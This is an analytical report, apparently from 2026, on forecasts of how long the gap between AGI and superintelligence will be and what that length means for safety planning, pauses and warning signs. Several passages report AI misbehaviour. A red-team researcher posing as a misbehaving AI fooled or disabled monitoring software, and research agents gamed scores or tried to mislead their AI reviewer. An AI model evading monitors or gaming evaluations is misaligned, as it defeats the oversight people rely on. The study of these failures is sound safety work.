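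Learning to choose which drugs to test on people would be much slower. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, often after most of a decade. If an AI raised this to 15%, a company would need results from nearly 700 drugs chosen by the AI and as many chosen the old way to detect the improvement with the same reliability. Even if the company could afford to run all these trials at once, ten rounds of learning would take most of a century.

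The general reason, according to *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), is that researchers choose each new hypothesis in light of the last result, and a superintelligence would have to do the same. Running experiments in parallel produces more results at a time but doesn't remove this dependence. Genewein and colleagues call a similar limit the "embodied bottleneck". AI may propose new laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but it has to confirm them at the speed of chemical reactions and moving matter. It can't always use a simulation instead, because nobody can simulate a new organism or the weather precisely enough over long periods.

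Regulation adds to the delay in medicine. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) argues that clinical trials and the rules around them will hold medicine back more than ever in the age of AI, and that spending billions on faster laboratory research will not fix this.

But human experts have to wait for the same trials. An expert may see only a handful of drugs through development in a career, so an AI could match the best people without running any new trials. It could study the records of old trials and practise by predicting results that its developers had kept out of its training data. Slow experiments might therefore delay TED-AI very little, even in medicine. They would delay an AI that was far better than the experts at choosing drugs, because it would eventually learn all it could from the old records. They would delay the cures even more, as most people in the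 debate agree. Transformer gives the example of an AI that has to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

### Firms that keep their data

The recordings also require permission. Many companies depend on knowledge that their competitors lack, and those competitors could end up using an AI trained on it. Davidson says AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on the customers' data.

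Davidson expects high prices to persuade some firms to let AI developers train on their know-how. If a firm expects its know-how to earn $100 million, and an AI trained on it could earn $1 billion across the economy, the developer can offer $300 million and both sides gain. The firm could also keep its advantage by letting the developer train an AI that works only for that firm. AI would then learn more slowly, because it could not pool the experience of many firms. Davidson admits that even these deals could fail, since managers may want to keep running their own business, employees may resist training their replacements, and firms may not trust the developer to keep its word.

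Competition is his main reason for optimism. If ten firms have similar know-how, one sale makes the other nine firms' secrets less valuable, so each has a reason to sell early. Once one firm uses AI to cut costs, the rest will find it hard not to follow. This argument seems right for software support or accounting. It is less convincing for TSMC, which has few serious rivals in making the most advanced chips, and for courts, public hospitals and government agencies, which do not lose customers to faster competitors.

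Davidson guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion. This estimate leaves out much of what the best experts do. A TED-AI in the full sense would also have to match the people whose employers refused to cooperate.

### Whether experience can be copied

Transformer traces the dispute to how much real-world data an AI needs. Part of the dispute is over whether research AI will soon invent an AI that learns efficiently from little data, but Reed would expect a delay even if it did. He thinks each of the many skills involved takes real experience to learn, and that even a very efficient learner cannot learn from data that nobody has collected. Davidson's plan assumes that other people's recorded experience, plus a little practice, can replace years of doing the job.

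Human careers give Reed some support. Very able people take a decade or more to become good surgeons, even with textbooks, videos and colleagues to learn from. But a trainee can watch only a few thousand operations and has to practise alone. A thousand copies of an AI could each spend a month in a different workplace and pool what they learned, gaining 83 years of practice in total. Pooling would work well for skills made up of many short episodes, such as diagnosing faults or negotiating small contracts, but badly for steering a company or a research programme over ten years, because none of the copies would have seen the tenth year.

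## How long forecasters expect the gap to be

Most published forecasts give a date for AGI or for superintelligence, and forecasters can change that date without changing the gap they expect between the two. Many forecasters moved their dates earlier in November 2026, after METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people drew from this finding. He became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence.

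Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. After METR's findings, he thinks the first link is much stronger, because about two years of progress in ability had added far more labour than he expected. The findings changed his view of the second link only slightly. A doubled pace is hard to reconcile with the view that extra labour barely helps without more chips, but the supply of chips could still cap progress at several times today's pace. He thinks the third link is a bit stronger than he did before, and that an intelligence explosion "could still go either way".

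Unlike forecasts of when AGI will arrive, forecasts of the gap can't build up a track record until AGI exists. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra's 2020 report, which started from the computation needed to train something like a human brain, gave a median of 2050.

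### Forecasts of months to two years

On 10 November 2026, all the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected a SAR to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

These numbers imply a short wait between the two milestones. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a SAR arrives in 2027, with every month equally likely, and a 35% chance that a TED-AI arrives by the end of that year. If the wait is always the same length, it must be about five months.

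Only two of the six methods that Lifland and colleagues used forecast anything after the SAR. The other four forecast when the gap starts, by extending a trend, such as how much faster Anthropic's staff say AI makes them, until it reaches the SAR. They put that date between July 2027 and mid-2028.

In Davidson's toy model, one of the two longer-range methods, superintelligence arrives about a year after November 2026, but only if AI can keep accelerating its own progress on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson is unsure that it can, so one year is not his overall forecast. If he gave that case a 50% chance and expected at least five years otherwise, his median could be anywhere between one year and five.

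The other method uses the AI Futures Model itself. The forecasters kept only the simulated runs in which AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, and the median date for a SAR moved to February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates became later, because AI's contribution was growing more slowly than in most of the runs they had kept. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7, so the remaining runs are unusual. If the model missed the speed-up because it leaves something out, such as a jump in computing power for experiments, those runs may be a poor guide to what happens after the SAR.

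The model's estimate of the gap depends mostly on how quickly AI improves at research taste, which nobody can yet measure well. With Kokotajlo's settings, ASI follows one year after the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. According to a comment from the AI Futures Project, changing only the research taste setting from Kokotajlo's 3.0 to a colleague's 2.1 lengthens the gap to 1.75 years.

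The project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, also had AI go from full automation of coding to superintelligence in about a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, this transition would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The calculation slows every part of the scenario equally, so it does not test whether progress changes pace once AI reaches human level.

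Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November he thought AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he expects such an AI to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-6 (2026), so he is assuming that research goes about six times as fast. By the end of that year, he expects AI to be as generally capable as people, and then to quickly become better than them at everything.

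Other prominent statements from that month are about dates and set only an upper limit on the gap. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. If that happened, an AGI that arrived after the interview would precede superintelligence by less than a year, but his estimate does not limit the gap in the other two thirds of cases. Cotra also gets superintelligence within a year from what she calls a naive extrapolation, which holds only if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 a little below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

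### Longer forecasts and surveys

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees mainly about the feedback loop. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives a 10% to 20% chance that within three years AI will speed up its own development enough to make about ten years of progress in six months, with chips held fixed. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, although he expects AI to beat any video game on the Steam store by the end of 2027. He evidently expects a long period of impressive but incomplete AI. That period could fall before or after AGI, depending on how AGI is defined, so his 2040 date doesn't determine the length of the gap.

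Tadepalli thinks superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely but also does not estimate how long the gap will be. The estimates of five to twenty years or more between a SAR and a TED-AI are rough judgments, much less detailed than the AI Futures Project's distributions.

Burtsev cites the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which 205 experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, with the middle half of answers running from 2039 to 2065. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, with 2,778 respondents, gave medians of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69 years between those two dates are not an estimate of the gap between AGI and superintelligence, because automating all labour requires employers to adopt the machines, and a machine that beats people at every task may already be close to superintelligence.

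These dates are also unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that the 2047 date is 13 years earlier than the one from a survey a year before, while the date for full automation moved by 48 years. Rewording the same question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, estimates for AGI have moved from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reports polls from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within thirty. The most-cited researchers who replied gave 5% and 50%. The polls predate large language models, so they mainly show that experts once considered a gap of decades normal.

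| Forecast | From | To | Length | Main assumption | Catch-up slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | TED-AI | months, by implication | automated research speeds up all progress | left out |
| Kokotajlo's settings, reported by the AI Futures Project, undated | Automated Coder | ASI | 1 year, or 1.75 with a colleague's setting | research taste improves quickly | left out |
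| *AI 2027* at 65% of its pace, Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026 | full automation of coding | superintelligence | about 1.5 years | the whole scenario stretches evenly | left out |
| Davidson's toy model, November 2026 | November 2026 | superintelligence | about 1 year | software progress accelerates on fixed chips | not stated |
| Davidson's essay on data, 2026 | start of the explosion | end of the explosion | 7.5 months instead of 5, as an example | data problems slow every stage equally | included |
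| Patel, November 2026 | AI that can do AI research | generally capable AI | about 1 year | research goes about six times as fast | considered, but no allowance |
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel, November 2026 | November 2026 | superintelligence | one-in-three chance within 1 year | developers do not slow down | not stated |
| Sceptics about data | SAR | TED-AI | 5 to 20 years or more | real-world data is slow to collect | partly included |
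| Polls of 2012 and 2013 | human-level AI | superintelligence | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 | respondents' judgment | not stated |

The table overstates the disagreement in places, because the rows measure different intervals. An Automated Coder may arrive well before a SAR, so Kokotajlo's one year covers more of the development process than the few months in the first row.

### Burtsev's model of the gap

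The equations in Burtsev's paper of September 2026 show why the gap depends so heavily on the strength of feedback. Capability x runs from 0, today's level, to 1, the limit of current methods. AGI is at 0.50 and ASI at 0.80. With no feedback from AI to research, and time in years,

dx/dt = (1 − x)² / 24

Progress slows as AI approaches the limit, falling to a quarter of today's speed at AGI and 4% at ASI. AI takes 24x/(1 − x) years to reach level x, which is 24 years for AGI (x = 0.5) and 96 for ASI (x = 0.8), so the gap is 72 years. The thresholds, like the timescale, are illustrative, and the gap depends heavily on them. It would be 32 years if ASI were at 0.70 and 192 years if ASI were at 0.90.

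Feedback multiplies the speed of progress by an amount that depends on how capable AI was half a year earlier, since an improvement takes time to reach the next system. Its strength is a. If a is 3 and every useful contribution from AI reaches the next system, a gain of 0.1 in capability makes research about 35% more productive. Burtsev then defines a reproduction number, by analogy with epidemics:

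R = a × χ × (1 − x) / 2

Here χ is the share of AI's potential contribution that survives testing and gets into the next system. It is one half today and approaches 1 as AI improves. Improvements compound when R is above 1.

| Feedback strength a | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Gap in years | R at AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 53 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 12 | 0.74 |
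| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 | 3.7 |

When a is 3, R rises just above 1 early on and falls back below 1 before AGI. When a is 6, R stays above 1 until about halfway between the AGI and ASI thresholds, and when a is 15, R is still above 1 at ASI.

Weak feedback brings AGI forward by less than three years but ASI by 22 years, because its effects keep accumulating until ASI arrives. People who nearly agree on when AGI will arrive can therefore disagree by decades about the gap, and surveys of AGI dates cannot resolve that disagreement.

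Burtsev also models a limit on physical infrastructure. In this scenario, ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, data centres have twice what AGI needs when it arrives, and their capacity grows by about 28% a year. Reaching the level ASI needs then takes almost 16 years, however strong the feedback is. If capacity instead grew 3.3-fold a year, the recent rate for AI chips that Cunningham and colleagues cite, it would take a little over three years. Both figures assume that better algorithms do not reduce the hundredfold requirement, which is a strong assumption when AI is improving the algorithms.

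### Adding a catch-up slowdown

Davidson's essay on data is the clearest example of a forecaster quantifying the catch-up slowdown. The AI Futures Model omits the slowdown by assuming that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Kokotajlo told Patel that AI's inefficient use of data would "melt away relatively quickly" once research accelerates, which in effect treats the slowdown as brief. Burtsev's curve slows smoothly from today onwards as methods approach their limit, with no particular change at the level of human experts.

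Cindy Wu objected to Patel that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that AI can improve on without cheating, and producing the data to do it. Patel replied that good general measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters a new video game. He also described a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better artificial data, and AI researchers can work on both without experts from other fields.

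This addresses the worry about hiring experts better than the worry about running out of them. Filtering selects the best of what people have written, so it should help less once a model has learned from that material. Artificial data could then provide further gains, but the finding does not separate its contribution from filtering's. Another limitation is that the study is about pretraining, whereas developers pay specialists mostly for work on later stages of training.

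Doubling each forecast length roughly accounts for the slowdown, and is about the most that Davidson expects. Patel's one year from automated research to general ability would become two. If AI matched the best AI researchers by 2028, his forecast of expert-level AI in every field by 2030 would still barely hold.

A slowdown that hardly matters over a decade can have a much larger effect on a forecast with a near deadline. In the earlier example, a five-month wait between a SAR and a TED-AI gave a 35% chance that both would arrive before 2028. If the wait doubles to ten months, the SAR has to arrive in the first two months of 2027, and the chance falls to 10%. Doubling the whole wait may overstate the slowdown, since AI would still be catching up with experts in many fields during that time.

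In Burtsev's model, halving the baseline pace of research from AGI onwards would double the 72-year gap. With feedback, the proportional increase would be somewhat smaller, because slower progress gives each improvement more time to reach the next system. The 12-year gap would grow to at most 24 years, and the 0.45-year gap to at most 0.9. Uncertainty about the strength of feedback matters far more here than a constant slowdown, but a slowdown that grew with each step could also weaken the feedback.

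The sceptics who expect a gap of five to twenty years already base that estimate on the shortage of real-world data, so doubling it would probably count the same difficulty twice.

### What the record of past forecasts can show

Todd compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who had read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

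Forecasters, including Todd, have underestimated AI's recent progress in software and its revenue growth. Todd expected models to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast, but models reached 53% a year early. Most forecasters thought AI would complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies were at $100 billion by July. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

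*AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted. That record is little evidence for its forecast of a one-year transition to superintelligence, because nearly all the results so far come from AI approaching the level of human experts, where the catch-up hypothesis also predicts rapid progress. Someone who expected AI to reach expert level quickly and then slow down could have made the same forecasts for 2026 as someone who expected an intelligence explosion.

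The forecasts that missed are not independent of each other either. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and he often placed his estimates halfway between the old trend and the new one. A forecaster who guessed right about that trend would have done well on several benchmarks, but this is closer to one success than to many. The guess also required no view about AI that has run out of human work to learn from.

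Mathematics is the main exception, since AI surpassed the experts there much sooner than almost anyone had predicted. This is some evidence for a short gap, but only for work that a program or a proof can check.

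## What the length of the gap means for safety planning and warning time

Nobody can yet forecast whether the gap will last months or decades, so AI safety planners have to work out how much depends on its length. A long gap would give them more time with human-level AI, which could help them make superintelligence safe but could also do serious harm itself.

### Two schedules that end in the same year

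Suppose superintelligence arrives at the start of 2036, and AGI arrives five years earlier on one schedule and one year earlier on the other. The table measures warning time from the start of 2027.

| AGI arrives | Superintelligence arrives | Warning before AGI | Time with human-level AI for safety research | Exposure to its misuse or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 2036 | 4 years | 5 years | 5 years |
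| 2035 | 2036 | 8 years | 1 year | 1 year |

The last two columns match because the AIs that could do safety research are also the ones that criminals could misuse or that could go wrong.

People who trust the forecasts have nine years' warning of superintelligence on both schedules. Others may take the prospect seriously only once AGI exists, which leaves them five years if AGI arrives in four years, or one year if it arrives in eight. But the earlier arrival also halves the time to prepare for AGI itself, including the time to secure the models against theft.

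A catch-up slowdown would have a different effect, because it doesn't make AGI arrive sooner. If AGI arrives in 2031 either way, the slowdown might move superintelligence from 2032 to 2036. People would still have four years' warning of AGI, and they would gain four more years between AGI and superintelligence. This is probably why many people who fear a sudden intelligence explosion would, as Transformer reports, be relieved if data shortages slowed it.

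### Time to find failures and write laws

Human-level AI may fail in some of the same ways as a superintelligence, but while people can still notice and repair the damage. Developers can also look for weaknesses before an AI exploits them. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. Monitors that also had access to the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

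A company that finds a weakness in an AI system can fix it and test again. If each round of testing and repair takes six months, a five-year gap between AGI and superintelligence allows ten rounds, while a one-year gap allows two. Repeated testing helps less with failures that appear only in much more capable systems.

The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. At that pace, a legislature that started work when AGI arrived could finish within a five-year gap but not a one-year gap. Even checking on AI once a year may be too slow. Sarma and colleagues recommend following several indicators in real time if transformative abilities could arrive in the late 2020s.

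### Alignment research done by AI

The largest benefit of a long gap could be that human-level AI does much of the research needed to align a superintelligence (make it reliably do what its developers intend). AI can already do some of this work. The best evidence is that automated researchers at Anthropic fixed measurable failures better than ideas from 28 people did.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five agents up to 48 hours to reduce each of ten alignment failures in small models. For all ten, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

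The comparison gave the agents an advantage over people. Each human researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing the results, while the agents could keep trying. Choosing the best of about 150 noisy scores also makes the agents look better than they are. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They conclude that AI can supply many promising methods for people to refine, at about $4 an hour per agent, while they paid the researchers $150 an hour. Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

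In a second experiment, a weaker model trained a slightly stronger one, as might happen repeatedly during the gap. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best resulting version scored 65% on an automated test of the ten failures, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. That version needed about 2,400 training examples, at least a hundred times fewer than published methods for other models use. But the training and the test covered the same ten kinds of failure, so the result is weak evidence about alignment in general.

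Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Some tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their plans. None of the confirmed cases became a reported method, but these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and agents that tried harder might have succeeded.

Harder alignment problems will also take longer to test. At half an hour of training per method, five agents working in parallel could test 150 methods in 15 hours. If a failure appeared only after an AI had worked for three days, the same five agents would need three months to test 150 methods. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than ability, where feedback is easier to get. They also point out that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too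 minor in weaker models for anyone to study.

The value of a longer gap therefore depends on how much safety research people can hand over to AI. Suppose human researchers produce one unit of research a year, and human-level AI raises this to ten. By 2036, the schedule with AGI in 2031 produces 4 + 50 = 54 units, and the schedule with AGI in 2035 produces 8 + 10 = 18. If nobody can check the AI's work well enough to rely on it, people have to do the research themselves, and both schedules produce nine units. In 2026, people still had to do a lot of alignment research themselves, given how poorly models judged research proposals.

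### Living longer with human-level AI

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the serious risks of AI as losing control of it, its use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. None of these requires an AI smarter than the best human experts. A million copies of an expert-level AI could search for security flaws in every hospital and power company at once, and a long gap gives criminals and hostile governments more years to use such AI.

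The extra years could be worth this danger if people use them to make superintelligence much safer. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing an irreversible disaster if it arrives after a one-year gap, and each year with human-level AI carries a 2% chance of one. A five-year gap is then safer overall only if the extra research cuts the 20% to about 13% or less. If the yearly risk is 5%, the research has to cut the 20% to below 2%, which would be hard to achieve in four extra years.

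These numbers are invented, and the yearly risk would probably change. It could fall as people learned to monitor AI and fixed security flaws, or rise as copies became cheaper and more people obtained them. AIs that can't outthink their defenders are also easier to defend against. Still, anyone who argues that a long gap is safer needs to show that people can control human-level AI for as long as the gap lasts.

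### A plateau that ends suddenly

People might not see steady progress toward superintelligence during a long gap. On Kosoy's account, AI could improve very little for years and then improve rapidly once researchers found what was missing.

Companies would probably keep buying chips during the plateau. If the stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year, as it has recently, a company that found the missing idea after one year could apply it to 3.3 times as many chips as it had at the start. After five years, it would have about 390 times as many. The longer the plateau lasted, the larger the jump at the end could be, and no trend in the models' abilities would show when it was coming.

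The years before the jump would still be useful for preparation. A new idea may take months of experiments to develop, and laws, secure data centres and teams of evaluators do not depend on how an AI learns. Alignment methods might depend on it, so researchers could spend five years learning to align AIs that reason much as people do, and then find that the methods fail on an AI that learns in a completely different way.

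Progress could also stop for long enough that people mistake the plateau for a permanent limit. In the first year above expert level, a brief slowdown and a lasting one can look the same. Politicians would then face pressure to drop expensive precautions, and safety researchers might move to problems that seemed more urgent. Kokotajlo told MIT Technology Review that lengthening his forecast by a few years felt like getting "a better prognosis from my doctor". According to Transformer, he has since shortened it again by 11 months. A partial remedy is to agree in advance on what evidence would reopen the question, as Sarma and colleagues recommend for forecasts generally.

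### Rivals who catch up

A leading company can take extra care only while it is ahead. On the invented scale used earlier, where AI gains 10 points a year up to expert level and 4 a year after that, a company with a one-year lead starts 10 points ahead but is only 4 points ahead once both companies have passed expert level.

The company still has a year's lead, so it could stop for almost a year without losing first place. But that lead is a much smaller advantage during a plateau, which matters if the company hopes to use its better AI to defend against a rival's dangerous one. A plateau also gives more companies and governments time to build human-level AI, and any agreement to slow down would then need more parties to sign it.

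Theft could remove even the one-year lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a SAR in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the training method, and maybe the model. A long gap would allow more time for theft, but also for improving security.

A plateau could make it easier to agree on a slowdown. A company gives up less by waiting six months when six months of research brings little improvement. But the incentive to cheat would return as soon as one company suspected that another had found a way past the plateau.

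### Signs that the gap is closing

Anthropic has the clearest early warning threshold for automated AI research. According to Cotra, the company meets it if it sees or expects overall progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from automated research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

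Outsiders learned late that Anthropic might have crossed this threshold. On 5 November, METR published its view that the models of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier, had plausibly done so. Around the same time, Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that the company had already met it.

Sixteen weeks matters more when progress is accelerating. If the pace doubled every six months, a company that crossed the threshold on 15 July would be progressing at about three times the old rate by 5 November.

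The measurements are also too imprecise for a sharp threshold. METR's main estimate of 1.9 came with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes 2. If the interval kept the same proportions, a company that waited until it was confident of a doubling would act at a central estimate of about 2.5, rather than the 1.4 or so at which a doubling first became possible. The lower figure makes more sense for a warning, because a false alarm would lead to an extra investigation, while a missed doubling could leave no time to respond.

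Anthropic's earlier evidence was weaker still. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that came out later.

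Outsiders have even less evidence. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. He supports a proposal that Congress use its legal powers to demand the full evidence. Brinsa suggests watching the date when most of a company's staff get access to a new model, because a model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it.

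Sarma and colleagues propose simpler triggers for governments. Governments would reassess plans based on long timelines if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research. The first trigger has arguably already been met, since Redwood Research's agents did months of useful work on large software projects almost unaided. The second is harder to check because companies hold the data and have commercial reasons not to share it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder.

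All these signs concern the approach to AGI. Anthropic could cross its threshold while people still directed the research, and the gap could then last one year or ten. A better sign of a short gap would be an AI that mastered an unfamiliar research method from a few examples, because weak sample efficiency is one of the main reasons to expect a catch-up slowdown. Another would be equal improvements coming faster and faster after AI had passed experts. A company could see either sign well before outsiders, unless it had outside evaluators on site.

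### A waiting period between models

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for a law on advanced AI. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. After a company trained a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

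A wait of 60 to 90 days would give evaluators time to examine each model before it influenced the next. METR had 78 days of access to Anthropic for its study of research speed, so the wait would be about long enough for one investigation of that size.

The rule would delay superintelligence only modestly. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it would delay a SAR by about two months and a TED-AI by about three and a half to five. These are medians of wide distributions, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The difference between the two delays suggests that the rule would lengthen the gap between the milestones by very roughly one and a half to three months.

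That extra time is useful if the wait for a TED-AI would otherwise be about five months, but minor if it would be five years. The rule slows the feedback from better AI to faster research, so it has the most effect when that feedback is strong, which is also when people have the least time. In a plateau where the AI barely contributes to finding the missing idea, the rule would hardly matter until somebody found that idea.

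Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait on its own. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the takeoff would delay a SAR by about two weeks and a TED-AI by about four. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers the wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that Claude would go through six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous capability. One wait per generation would then add only 12 weeks, even if research stopped completely during each wait.

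Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a training delay. In Lifland's model, holding back a pretraining run for six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Pausing one visible part of AI development can therefore postpone dangerous abilities for much less time than the pause lasts.

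### A pause

The AI Futures Project wants companies to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, and wants the United States to use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing the lead. He also favours limiting how much computing power companies may use for AI research.

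This plan doesn't rely on a naturally long gap. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, even with AI's help on safety research, and that the American lead over China is far too short to allow that. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He wants to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, expects AI to bring great benefits for medicine and the fight against poverty, and believes companies can build it safely. Lifland argues that the pause should come with a serious attempt at a deal with China, and should end if the attempt fails.

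The case for a pause is much stronger if the gap will be short, because a pause may then be the only way to get years of preparation. If a catch-up slowdown would provide those years anyway, a pause before AGI could delay both the benefits of AI and the point when AI can do most of the safety research. But an advantage of a pause over a natural slowdown is that people would not spend the extra years exposed to human-level AI. Negotiators would also have to decide what to do with new chips made during the pause, since a growing stock could make progress very fast once the pause ended.

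### Plans for a short gap and a long one

Mowshowitz advises against betting on either case. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 might allow, or if it assumes that everything important will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. He has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it that year.

A plan to leave most alignment research to human-level AI fails the first test, because the gap might be too short to do the research and check it. A plan that spends a safety organisation's whole budget in 2027 fails the second test. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz describes Amodei's approach as careful engineering with moderate caution, and he also doubts that this will be enough.

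He also distinguishes the arrival of superintelligence from the point of no return, after which people's decisions no longer make a practical difference. The point of no return could come first, for instance if companies had already handed their research and security to AIs that nobody could safely switch off. People would then have less time to change course than the full length of the gap.

Some measures are useful whether the gap is short or long. Amodei and Lifland both want independent evaluators inside AI companies, with roughly the access that employees have. These evaluators could raise the alarm within days instead of months if the gap is short, and could notice when a plateau was ending if it is long. An agency could also extend a waiting period to suit the speed of progress, but it would need to know about a new model before the company started using it for research.
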